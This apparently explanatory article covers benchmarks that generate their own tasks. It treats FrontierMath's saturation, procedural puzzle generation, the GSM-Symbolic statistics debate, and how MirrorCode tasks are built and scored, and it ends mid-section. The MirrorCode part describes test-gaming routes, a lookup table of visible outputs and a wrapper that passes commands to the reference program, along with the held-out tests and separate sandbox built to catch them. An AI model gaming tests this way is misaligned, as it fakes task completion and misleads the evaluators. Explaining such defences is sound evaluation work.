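# Benchmarks that generate their own tasks, with MirrorCode as the main example

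## Why fixed benchmarks run out, and what generating tasks offers

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a set of problems that researchers use to measure and compare what AI systems can do. Most benchmarks are fixed, meaning that people write the problems once and each new system gets the same set. Once the best systems solve nearly all of the problems, their scores cluster just under 100%, and researchers can't tell from the scores which system is better or how much harder a problem each could solve. Researchers call this saturation.

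One way around this is to build a generator that produces the problems, so that their number and difficulty can grow as AI systems improve. The generator may be a program, a pipeline or another AI model. MirrorCode is a benchmark that takes a similar approach. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, and METR, which tests how much AI systems can do on their own, released it in June 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced it with the question of how large a software project AI can complete by itself. In MirrorCode, an AI system has to rebuild an existing program that it can run but whose source code it cannot read.

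### The parts of a benchmark

A task is one problem and the rule for scoring the answer. Scoring requires an answer key, which determines the right result. The key may be a stored number, a program that solves the problem, a program that checks a proposed solution, or older software whose output counts as correct by definition.

FrontierMath, for example, is a benchmark of several hundred original problems by expert mathematicians. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, can take a specialist days. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model reads the problem, reasons in writing, can run Python code for calculations, and submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none. The solve rate is the share of attempts that meet the full pass condition.

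The AI models tested here are agents, meaning that they act through tools over many steps. The software that gives an agent its tools and manages its memory is called the scaffold. Language models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one, and the token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt. On FrontierMath the limit is 1,000,000 tokens, and at 660,000 the model must submit whatever answer it has. For MirrorCode's public leaderboard, Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens per attempt, ten thousand times as many, and seven days.

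### Fourteen months of FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI published Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems. It released two as public samples and tested systems on the other 48, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The best score at launch was about 5%. In mid-July, Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 6.3% (three of 48 problems) and that most other leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, scored 0%.

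GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, in the run that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then reached 19%. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of 41 problems and which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. On 12 September a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), said that Astra had also solved the last problem no AI system had solved before, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

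The first and last scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly hitting the old limit, and in June 2026 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Neither change comes close to explaining the rise. Even if all 19 had been unsolvable as first written, about 30 sound problems remained, and the best system in July 2025 solved about three.

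Another doubt arises because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems, with their solutions. If that access had helped its models, they should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI held back. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the held-back problems, though with so few problems the gap may be chance. Astra missed at most one problem in all, so the problems OpenAI had seen can hardly explain its score.

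By the end of September, the tier could no longer measure differences between the leading models. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a third-party leaderboard, lists a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at 100% in a run by Epoch AI on 29 September. Sol solved only one more problem than Astra, which is too small a difference to show that either model is better at mathematics.

### Is a harder benchmark worth the price?

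Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* (1 May 2026) discussed the problem four months before Tier 4 fell. The host, Anson Ho, said that most new benchmarks last for months and good ones for a year or two, while some now cost millions of dollars. His guests were Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, and Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who built most of MirrorCode.

Adamczewski wanted to find kinds of task where you can "take the same setup and crank up the difficulty as much as you want". Ideally the difficulty would have no upper limit, but he thought a very high one might be enough. MirrorCode is his attempt to do this for software. AI systems rebuild programs that could in principle range from ten lines of code to tens of millions, the size of the Linux kernel, while the instructions and scoring method stay the same. He meant the benchmark to be very hard,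 but acknowledged that systems had already mastered many of its early tasks before it came out.

Burnham was less troubled by saturation. He argued on the Epoch AI podcast that even a benchmark on which systems score 100% on the day of release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression that AI has improved with a definite statement of what it can now do. This seems right, but a full score gives only a lower bound on ability at tasks of that kind. It also cannot rank two systems that both reach it, and many people read leaderboards for that ranking. Adamczewski said that we would be much worse off if every benchmark were saturated, and that whoever then had the only unsaturated one would hold something very valuable.

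Burnham agreed that benchmarks become more expensive as AI becomes capable of more impressive tasks, but he suspected that the benefits would keep pace, since it matters more to know the limits of a powerful system than of a weak one. He suggested measuring spending on benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue, which has also grown. He pointed to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and tested on one another in 2023. It was expensive for its time, and he estimated that it lasted two years.

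Neither of them quantified the benefits, so the argument rests on a guess about what people will pay. In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, which AI Engineer (2026) summarises, a speaker named Heiner illustrated the costs with a hypothetical set of 1,000 coding tasks that each take a software engineer 60 hours to create. At a salary of $500,000 for 2,000 hours a year, that comes to $15,000 per task and $15 million for the set. At that price, a benchmark that lasts only a year would be an unattractive purchase.

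Ho then raised the problem that a team may work on a benchmark for six months and finish after AI systems have already caught up. Burnham suggested testing the idea early by manually giving a coding agent one sample task, seeing how far it gets, and dropping the project if it succeeds. Adamczewski would put more people on the parts of the work that can be done in parallel and use AI for the rest. When pressed for a number, he guessed that AI made him about twice as fast, but noted that people are bad at judging their own speedup.

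People can still write or choose harder fixed tasks, and Epoch AI continues to do so. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, consists of 68 unsolved problems from the long list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two (3%) and the four other systems solved none, so AI systems still have plenty of room to improve beyond Tier 4. But Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who knows these problems well, had to pick the 68 from 652 open ones, and Epoch AI concedes that his selection is highly subjective. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), builders can still find tasks that defeat AI if they give up text-only problems, short tasks, easy grading or the requirement that human experts do better, but this takes more time and money.

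With a generator, most of the work goes into the setup, and each further task should then take little effort. How little depends on how much of the process still needs a person.

### Three meanings of "scalable"

People who call a benchmark scalable may mean that it can supply more tasks, that it can supply harder ones, or that it leaves room for a larger budget per task. These properties have different effects, and a benchmark can have one without the others.

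More tasks make a score more precise. If a system solves a share *p* of *n* unrelated tasks, the standard error of that share, a measure of how far chance may have moved it, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Gemini 3 Pro's 19% on the 48 problems of Tier 4 therefore had a standard error of about 6 percentage points, while its 38% on the 290 private problems of FrontierMath's easier tiers had one of about 3. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. New tasks can also replace old ones that have leaked into the text companies train their models on. But new tasks don't help against saturation if they are no harder than the old ones, because a system that solves 97% of fifty tasks will solve about 97% of five thousand like them.

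The number of tasks can also overstate how varied a benchmark is. The public part of MirrorCode has 132 tasks, but they involve only 22 programs, each of which must be rebuilt in six programming languages. A system that fails on a program in one language will probably struggle with it in another, so the 132 results provide less information than results on 132 unrelated programs would.

Postponing saturation requires harder tasks, so a generator needs a difficulty parameter. This is a setting that makes tasks harder when increased, such as the size of a puzzle or the length of the program to be rebuilt. Adamczewski's plan for MirrorCode relies on length. The largest programs he had ready in May 2026 had roughly 100,000 lines, far short of the tens of millions he had in mind as the upper end.

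Giving agents a larger budget leaves the tasks unchanged but makes failures more informative, because an agent that runs out of tokens might have succeeded with more. Epoch AI raised the FrontierMath limit for this reason, and its *MirrorCode* criticizes other coding benchmarks on the same grounds, since many allow between $1 and $10 per attempt on work that would take a person weeks. One attempt at one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days. Larger budgets tend to raise scores, so they can make a benchmark saturate sooner. They also make it more expensive to add tasks. The MirrorCode leaderboard uses 30 tasks with three attempts each, and if every attempt cost $2,600, testing a single model would cost $234,000.

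### Where generated tasks come from

The oldest method uses templates and puzzles. A program fills the blanks in a word problem with new numbers, or creates a new maze or logic grid according to rules. The same program works out the answer as it builds the task, or a separate program solves the task or checks proposed answers.

A newer method starts from existing software. The benchmark's builders run a working program on many inputs and record what it prints. The recorded output is the answer key, so it is correct by definition, even where a user might call it a bug. Programmers have already put years of work into such software for other purposes, so the builders don't have to invent complex tasks themselves.

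MirrorCode counts as a benchmark that generates its own tasks, but it is not fully automatic. People chose its 25 programs and checked that they made fair tasks. The three authors contributed programs, as did Florian Brand, Giles Edkins, Allen Hart and Daniel O'Connell. Some test inputs come from the programs' own test suites, some come from real data, and some were generated with the help of language models. Adamczewski also asked AI models to suggest programs. He found that they lacked taste, but they could suggest so many programs that he could keep asking for more and choose among them himself. Newer models already made better suggestions.

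AI models can also write the tasks, in any field they can describe. The model then supplies the answer key too, as a proposed answer or a set of tests, and the builders have to confirm it by running code, comparing several models' answers or asking a person. Burnham has not been impressed by the problems models gave him when he asked for research mathematics. He estimated that it would be six months to three years before people could simply ask an AI system for a finished benchmark, and leaned towards the later end.

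## Tasks generated from templates and puzzles

Making tasks from templates and puzzle rules is known as procedural generation. The program combines fixed rules with random choices, and it goes through much the same steps for every kind of task:

1. It starts a random number generator from a seed, which is just a whole number, and draws the parameters of the task, such as names, quantities or the size of a grid.
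2. It rejects draws that make no sense, for example a problem in which four children share 30 sweets equally, and draws again.
3. It writes out the problem by putting the values into prepared text.
4. It computes the answer with a solver, or attaches a checker that can judge any answer a model gives.
5. It stores the seed together with the settings and the version of the program.

The same seed always produces the same task, so researchers can repeat a test exactly or replace all its tasks by choosing new seeds.

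### A three-person puzzle

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) studies how language models give way when a user insists on a wrong answer. A program generates the study's logic puzzles by picking a random solution, adding true clues until no other solution fits, and then removing every clue it can while keeping that solution unique.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo run a race without ties, and the seed produces the finishing order Ben, Cleo, Ana. The program randomly draws true statements about this order. It might draw "Ben finished ahead of Ana", then "Cleo finished next to Ana", then "Cleo finished immediately ahead of Ana". Only six orders are possible, so the program can check each one against the statements.

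| Order | Ben ahead of Ana | Cleo next to Ana | Cleo immediately ahead of Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | no | no | no |
| Ana, Cleo, Ben | no | yes | no |
| Ben, Ana, Cleo | yes | yes | no |
| Ben, Cleo, Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Cleo, Ana, Ben | no | yes | yes |
| Cleo, Ben, Ana | yes | no | no |

The first clue leaves three possible orders, the second leaves two, and the third leaves only Ben, Cleo, Ana. The program then tries removing each clue in turn. Without "Ben finished ahead of Ana", the order Cleo, Ana, Ben would also fit, so the program keeps that clue. It removes "Cleo finished next to Ana" because the other two clues still leave a single order. Removing "Cleo finished immediately ahead of Ana" as well would leave three orders, so the program keeps it. The finished task therefore has two clues, and its answer key is the order the program started from.

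Listing every finishing order still works for ten people, who have 3,628,800 possible orders, but not for twenty, who have more than two quintillion. For larger puzzles, builders can use a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of true-or-false statements can all hold at once. The solver finds one solution, the builder adds a statement that rules it out, and the solver searches again. If the solver proves that no other solution exists, the first one is unique. Solvers can have bugs too, and *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* reports checking 12 pairs of questions with two different solvers.

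Checking that each puzzle has only one solution is worthwhile even for a small benchmark. *SymStep* (2026), which tests a way of checking a model's reasoning one step at a time, uses only 14 logic-grid puzzles, but the check found two in the original selection that had two valid solutions each. With only one answer stored per puzzle, the benchmark would have marked a model wrong for finding the other solution.

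### Two sources of the answer key

The race puzzle is an example of backward construction, in which the program chooses the answer first and builds the problem around it, so the answer is certain to fit. A generator can instead draw a random problem and solve it with an exact algorithm, which always finds the right answer if it finishes. For example, it might draw a random road map and then run a standard algorithm to find the shortest route between two towns.

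A builder who relies on an exact algorithm can only set problems that a computer can already solve in reasonable time. Backward construction doesn't have this limit. For example, a program can instantly multiply two large prime numbers and set the task of finding them from the product. If the product has 600 digits, no known method can find them on today's computers, but the program can still check a proposed answer with a single multiplication.

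Problems that are hard to solve but easy to check suit generators well. A program can check a completed Sudoku grid quickly, however long it took to fill, so scoring stays fast and reliable as the puzzles grow. If the checker accepts every valid answer, the puzzle doesn't need a unique solution. Uniqueness is hard to check because the solver has to rule out every alternative. It's also hard to check that a route is the shortest, because although measuring it is easy, the builder has to solve the problem to confirm that no shorter one exists.

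Some builders combine the two approaches. *ClassicLogic* (2026), a benchmark of classic puzzle games, starts from a solved grid and removes clues. After each removal, one solver finds all valid solutions to confirm that only one remains. A second solver uses only strategies up to the intended difficulty, and the removal stands only if this solver can still finish the puzzle. Solvers are also useful without a generator. The puzzles in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) come from puzz.link, a Japanese puzzle community, and a SAT solver confirms that each has exactly one solution.

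### Automatic item generation

Educational testers had a similar problem long before AI researchers did. A test question loses its value once it has circulated among students, and an expert has to write a new one. John Bormuth described automatic item generation in the 1960s ("item" is the testers' word for a question). *Module 34 Automated Item Generation* (Gierl and Lai, 2025) sets out a version in which a specialist writes a template, called an item model, and decides what content may go into it. A program then varies that content, and one item model can yield hundreds or even thousands of questions.

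*A feasibility study of on-the-fly item generation in adaptive testing* (Bejar, Lawless and colleagues, 2003) examined whether a test could generate questions while a candidate was taking it. The study based its question templates, called item models, on the quantitative section of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. An adaptive test chooses each question according to how the candidate did on the earlier ones, which requires knowing how hard every question is. Testers usually find this out by trying a question on many people. They can't do that with a question generated during the test, so they have to predict its difficulty from the template.

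The field therefore distinguishes two kinds of feature. Gierl, Zhou and Alves explain in *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering* that radicals are deep features that change how hard a question is, while incidentals are surface features that don't. If a program varies only the incidentals, the questions are isomorphic, meaning equally hard copies of one another. To get easier or harder questions, it must change at least one radical.

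Teaching material from the University of Cambridge gives the example of John, who has 15 sweets and shares 5 with Mary and 2 with Paul. The names and the sweets are incidentals. A third friend would add a subtraction, so the number of friends is probably a radical. The numbers are harder to classify. Changing 15 to 16 should not affect the difficulty, but changing it to 15,482 might. Testers can find out by giving both versions to students, but the result may not apply to language models.

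### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) in effect tested whether the names and numbers in a math problem make a difference to how well language models solve it. The researchers, most of them at Apple, started from GSM8K, more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. GSM8K was so popular that its test questions might have ended up in the models' training data.

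They turned 100 of the test questions into templates. For each template, they marked the names and numbers that could change, gave every variable a range, and wrote down the conditions for a sensible problem, often that a division must give a whole number. Automated checks confirmed that the original values met the conditions and led to the original answer. People then read ten random samples per template and rechecked any question that fewer than two of the tested models had answered correctly. Drawing 50 questions from each template produced 5,000 questions, or 50 versions of the 100-question test.

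Mirzadeh and colleagues gave these to 25 models and also made harder sets. One set added two clauses to each problem, such as a further price band and a discount. Another added a remark that contained a number but didn't affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
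|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on the average new version. Scores also varied between versions, more so when the numbers changed than when only the names did. The irrelevant remarks lowered scores the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The researchers suggested that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce reasoning steps from their training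 data.

### The statistical criticism

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov objected that chance could explain most of the drops on new names and numbers. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, lost 5.9 percentage points, but its score of 88% on the 100 original questions has a standard error of about 3.2 points. In a standard significance test of each model's two scores, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. They found weak evidence of a decline across the models as a group. But the drop from irrelevant remarks was significant for every model.

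The ICLR Blogposts analysis also found that the new questions might simply be harder. The template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed as an example comes from a problem about 62 toys, 14 of which are bouncy balls. Its ranges run from 100 to 500 for the total and from 85 to 200 for the balls, so it could never produce the original question, which is odd given the check that the original values meet all conditions. The analysis estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% for smaller ranges that include the original values. That difference is most of the model's observed drop, though a single template can't represent all 100.

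In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results on new names and numbers are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but they rejected those assumptions. They argued that someone who truly understands a question will also answer it correctly with the names changed, so there should be almost no chance variation to allow for. Gemma2-9b, by contrast, failed renamed versions of questions that it had answered correctly. The argument is fair for names but much weaker for numbers, because larger numbers do lead to more arithmetic mistakes.

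In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models. The earlier critics had only total scores, but this team could compare each question with its own variants, which is a more sensitive test. They found a significant effect in 8 of the 20 models. They also confirmed that the new questions tend to contain larger numbers. After they adjusted for this, the effect was no longer significant in 4 of those 8 models.

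Different models seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2 no longer had trouble with the variants when it could write a short Python function to do the arithmetic, which suggests that its errors came from calculation rather than reasoning. For Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation Długosz and colleagues found was patterns learnt in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues were therefore probably right about a few small models but wrong to generalise. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and none is recent.

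### Newer models on the same templates

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 2024 version of GPT-4o on 1,000 of the questions. Apple had not released the set with irrelevant remarks, so this test needed a new one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable remarks, but GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them to be irrelevant. For example, it accepted the remark that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls. It rejected the remark that the goods had been on sale for €12 each the month before, which leaves two possible prices in the problem.

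With all 945 remarks, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. With only the 117 that were kept, it fell by at most two percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This was also true of GPT-4o, so better models can't be the whole explanation. The original set may have contained many ambiguous problems, though nobody can check this without the data. I wouldn't treat the matter as settled, because 117 questions is a small sample and a second AI judge would have kept 36% of the remarks rather than 12%. Ambiguity also doesn't explain every error, since the kiwi problem has only one sensible reading.

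The results may also depend on the language. MGSM-Pro, by Kosei Uemura of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and others, applies the same method to word problems in nine languages. In many of the languages with little training text, accuracy fell sharply when only the digits changed. The same feature can therefore be an incidental for one model or language and a radical for another.

### Reasoning Gym and its successors

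GSM-Symbolic covers one kind of problem, but *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 generators for algebra, arithmetic, geometry, graphs, logic, games and other fields. Every generator has a program that checks answers, so scoring needs no human judgement. The builders also preferred tasks with very many possible answers, which makes lucky guesses rare, whereas one random guess in six is correct in the race puzzle.

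Each generator has three kinds of parameters. Difficulty parameters include the number of points in a graph or the length of a word, and structural parameters include the depth of a proof. Stylistic parameters, such as variable names, change the presentation but are not meant to affect the difficulty, like incidentals in educational testing.

On the hard settings, OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest at 63.5%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 59.5% and Grok 3 Mini at 55.1%. All three were specially trained in reasoning. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were not, scored 41.5% and 40.3%. Even the strongest models scored below 50% on games and other tasks that describe a spatial layout in text. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

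When tasks moved from easy to hard settings, o3-mini's score fell by 71.9 percentage points on code, 33.8 on graphs and 25.6 on algorithms. Stojanovski and colleagues took such drops as a sign of shallow competence, and suggested that models may recognise solution templates without having a robust method. But harder tasks lower almost anyone's score, so a drop doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a robust method. A person who knows how to multiply can be reliable with two-digit numbers and still make mistakes with ten-digit ones.

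Several of the 2026 successors are mainly for training models. *TRON* (2026) has 520 generators for visual puzzles, each with its own checker, and can produce new images and harder tasks during training. *Reasoning Core* (2026) is a broad collection of text tasks for training. Other projects still use puzzles to measure models. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) covers 21 grid puzzles at four levels, from trivial to hard for humans, and both scores a model's answer and reconstructs its reasoning path. It also describes two earlier benchmarks, ZebraLogic, in which models fail at logic grids as the number of constraints grows, and SATBench, which turns the formulas that SAT solvers work on into puzzles.

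### How much a million instances can test

A single template can yield a million tasks that all require the same steps. A model that can solve one three-person race puzzle can probably solve the others, so testing it on more of them shows almost nothing about what else it can do. GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 questions come from only 100 original problems, much as MirrorCode's 132 public tasks come from 22 programs. Reasoning Gym can produce an almost unlimited number of tasks, but of only about a hundred kinds.

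Stojanovski and colleagues argue that generated tasks remove the worry about memorisation because no two are identical. If the range of possible tasks is large, this does prevent a model from relying on memorised answers, but a model that practises on a generator can still learn the procedure that solves everything the generator produces.

Tools can also change what a task measures. If the builder used an exact solver, a known program can solve every task, and an agent that can run code may write or download that program. The task then mostly tests whether the agent can turn the clues into code. This can still be difficult. In *SymStep*'s comparison, a language model that had to write the complete solver code in one attempt solved none of the 14 puzzles. An agent that can read error messages and try again has a much easier job.

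Backward construction can produce tasks for which no good solving method exists, such as factoring a 600-digit number. But a task that every model fails doesn't distinguish between models any better than one that every model solves.

Testing a new kind of skill requires a new generator, with its own rules and checker. Stojanovski and colleagues acknowledge that such generators are hard to build for subjects that demand extensive knowledge or creativity, and for answers without a fixed structure. Their tasks end after a single answer, whereas writing a large program takes many rounds of coding, running and correcting.

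## How a MirrorCode task is built and scored

MirrorCode builds its long tasks from existing software. Every target is a command-line program. A user runs it by typing its name and some further text, called arguments, and it prints text in response. Such programs are easy to test because a script can enter the same command every time and record all the output.

One of MirrorCode's target programs is gotree, a toolkit for biologists who work with evolutionary trees. It has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go code. In a task based on gotree, an agent receives the documentation, a copy of the program to run, and some sample tests. It has to write a program that prints exactly what gotree prints.

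### The 25 target programs

The targets come from seven fields: Unix utilities (small tools for everyday jobs on a computer), data serialization and query tools, bioinformatics, interpreters, static analysis, cryptography and compression. An interpreter runs code written in a particular programming language, and a static analysis tool looks for faults in code without running it. Epoch AI classes ten of the programs as Small and the other 15 as Medium or Large.

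Clark (2026) gives the size of three targets in *Import AI 466*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. The original gotree has 16,000 lines, Apple's configuration language Pkl has 61,000, and qsv_select, which selects and reorders the columns of a data table, has 87,000. These counts are only a rough guide to the work involved. Qsv is a toolkit with dozens of commands, and the target appears to cover only one, so most of the 87,000 lines are probably irrelevant to the task.

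A line count can also be too low. On the Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski put Pkl at roughly 100,000 lines, well above Clark's figure, and even that count leaves out the libraries the original relies on. An agent can't download those libraries, so it has to write whatever it needs from them itself.

Epoch AI published 22 of the target programs and keeps three private, which makes it harder to train a model on those three. Each public program is paired with each of six languages, giving 132 tasks. The languages include Go, which many programmers use, and Ada, which has much less public code for a model to learn from.

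### What the agent can and cannot see

The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, without internet access. It can run the target program with any arguments but can't read the program file, so it can't work backwards from the file to the source code.

Being able to run the program matters because documentation is rarely complete. A manual may explain that a command sorts a list without mentioning how it orders two equal entries, or what it prints if the list is empty. Adamczewski said on the Epoch AI podcast that agents can run the program as much as they want to fill a gap in the documentation, see the exact output format or test a guess.

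The sample tests show the agent which parts of the program it has to rebuild. This is especially useful for a target like giac_subset, which, judging by its name, covers only part of a larger mathematics package.

Epoch AI withholds the source code so that the agent has to design the whole program. With the source code, it could translate the original piece by piece. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) tests that kind of translation by giving the agent the complete code and requiring an equivalent program in another language. Clark suspects that the exploration in MirrorCode is more important than the coding, because the agent learns how an unfamiliar system works purely by using it. I think this is partly right, but the agent can also learn much of what the program should do from the documentation and sample tests.

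### The reference program as answer key

MirrorCode uses the original program, called the reference program, as its answer key. The program gives the right output for any input, so nobody has to write answers or build a solver.

*SpecFirst* (2026), which studies agents that rebuild programs under similar conditions, defines a test as

*t* = (*a*, *s*, *B*(*a*, *s*)).

Here *a* stands for the arguments, *s* for any text passed to the program through its standard input, and *B*(*a*, *s*) for what the reference program *B* prints. The agent's program *C* passes the test when *C*(*a*, *s*) = *B*(*a*, *s*). The builders choose *a* and *s*, then run *B* to get the correct output. They can therefore get correct outputs for a thousand new inputs by running *B* a thousand times.

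The agent can also consult this answer key while it works. Seeing gotree's output for one tree doesn't ruin the task, because the agent still has to write code that handles every other tree. In most benchmarks, such as those made up of mathematics problems, a model that had seen the answer would only have to repeat it.

Software engineers use much the same method, called differential testing. They give the same input to two programs that should behave alike, such as two compilers for one language, and compare the results. If the results differ, at least one program is wrong, and the engineers have to find out which. MirrorCode doesn't need this last step, because the reference program always counts as right.

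Differential testing can only find differences on inputs that somebody tries. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026), whose *ProgramGym* project trains agents on tasks like MirrorCode's, point out that passing a finite set of tests shows agreement on the behaviour tested, not complete equivalence. The agent's program might match gotree on 2,000 inputs and differ on the next. A reference program therefore gives the builders the right answers, but they still have to choose good inputs.

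The program also has to be deterministic, meaning that it prints the same output every time it gets the same input. *SpecFirst* limits its definition to such programs. One of MirrorCode's small targets is uuid, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Tools with this name usually create random identifiers, and two correct programs would almost never print the same one. Checking for identical output only makes sense for functions with a repeatable result, such as deriving an identifier from a given name.

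The tests check only a program's output for a given input, so they don't depend on how the program was written. Unit tests, which call individual functions inside a program, are useless for a rewrite that divides up the work differently. *RepoMod-Bench* avoids them for this reason and tests programs only from the outside. In MirrorCode, the same gotree tests work for a version in Ada as well as one in Go, so a new language adds a task without requiring new expected outputs.

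### Test inputs and held-out tests

Each target has hundreds to thousands of tests, according to Epoch AI. The tests come from original test suites, real data and AI-assisted generation. These sources probably complement one another, because a program's own test suite covers what its developers thought worth checking and real data contains irregularities they would not have thought of.

Using a language model to propose inputs is less risky here than in benchmarks where the model also writes the answers. A poor input may make a test pointless, but the answer will still be correct. AI plays a larger part in *ProgramBench* (2026), a similar benchmark for which an agent generated the tests.

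Epoch AI holds out some of the tests, 34% on average, and uses them only for scoring. If the agent could see every test, it could store all the expected outputs in a table and look them up instead of rebuilding the program. Gotree has 2,001 tests, so about 680 are held out if its share is close to the average.

### A worked example

Suppose the target is a tiny invented command called uppath, which prints the folder that contains a given file or folder. The agent gets two visible tests, and there is one held-out test. Three possible solutions would give these results:

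| Test | Command | Reference program | Lookup table | Last-slash rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | `uppath home/ana/notes.txt` | `home/ana` | `home/ana` | `home/ana` | `home/ana` |
| Visible | `uppath notes.txt` | `.` | `.` | `.` | `.` |
| Held-out | `uppath home/ana/photos/` | `home/ana` | (nothing) | `home/ana/photos` | `home/ana` |

The lookup table contains the two visible inputs with their outputs and prints nothing for any other input, so it passes both visible tests and fails the held-out one. The agent couldn't fix this by running uppath on more paths and storing the results, because the held-out test's path is hidden from it and there are too many possible paths to store. The 26 letters and the slash alone can form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters.

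The last-slash rule is an honest attempt. It deletes the last slash and everything after it, or prints a dot (the usual sign for the current folder) if there is no slash. It also passes both visible tests, but it gives the wrong output when the path ends in a slash. Held-out tests therefore catch incomplete programs as well as cheating.

The corrected rule first removes any slash at the end of the path and then works as before. An agent could have discovered this by running `uppath` on a path like `home/ana/photos/`. The visible tests gave it no reason to try such a path, so it would have had to think of the case itself or find it in the documentation.

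Even the corrected rule may not match uppath for every path. If the path is a single slash, the rule removes it, finds no other slash and prints a dot, whereas the real command might print the slash. The three tests wouldn't reveal the difference, so the agent would still get full marks.

The held-out test's usefulness also depends on how it differs from the visible ones. If it had used `home/ben/notes.txt`, the last-slash rule would have passed, but the lookup table would still have failed because it doesn't contain that path.

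### How the agent works through a task

MirrorCode's scaffold builds on Inspect, a software library from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for testing AI models. The scaffold runs the model in a loop. The model calls a tool, the scaffold carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model uses the result to choose its next step.

The agent has a text editor and a shell for running commands and programs. It can use a tool called evaluate_testcases to run its code on the visible tests without ending the session, then fix any failures and try again. When it considers the program finished, it calls the submit tool.

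A long session soon produces more text than fits in the model's context window, the amount it can take in at once. The scaffold then shortens the older part of the conversation, a process called compaction. In UK AISI's Inspect, compaction starts by default at 90% of the context window. One method replaces earlier messages with a summary, while another removes all but the latest few tool results. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, compaction only affects what the model sees. The scaffold keeps the full history, so researchers can read the whole session afterwards.

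Compaction can cause an agent to forget what it has learnt. Yang and colleagues warn that as a session grows, an agent may lose track of requirements it observed earlier, so their scaffold makes the agent write down its findings before it starts coding. A MirrorCode agent can also recover because its code stays on disk, it can run the reference program again, and the visible tests show which known cases still fail. On the Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski said that such precise instructions let AI systems judge their own progress and keep working for many times the length of their context window.

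This helps less with behaviour that the visible tests don't cover. If an agent notices early on that uppath ignores a slash at the end of a path but later forgets, its program can pass every visible test and still get that behaviour wrong.

Long sessions also use up tokens quickly because the model rereads the conversation at every step. If the conversation contains 200,000 tokens and every rereading counts towards the budget, a billion tokens are enough for about 5,000 steps, and the leaderboard's budget of 10 billion is enough for about 50,000.

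### Running and comparing the submitted program

Once the agent has finished, the scaffold copies its code to a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the reference program. If the reference program were there, the agent could get perfect results by writing a short program that passes every command to the original and prints the reply.

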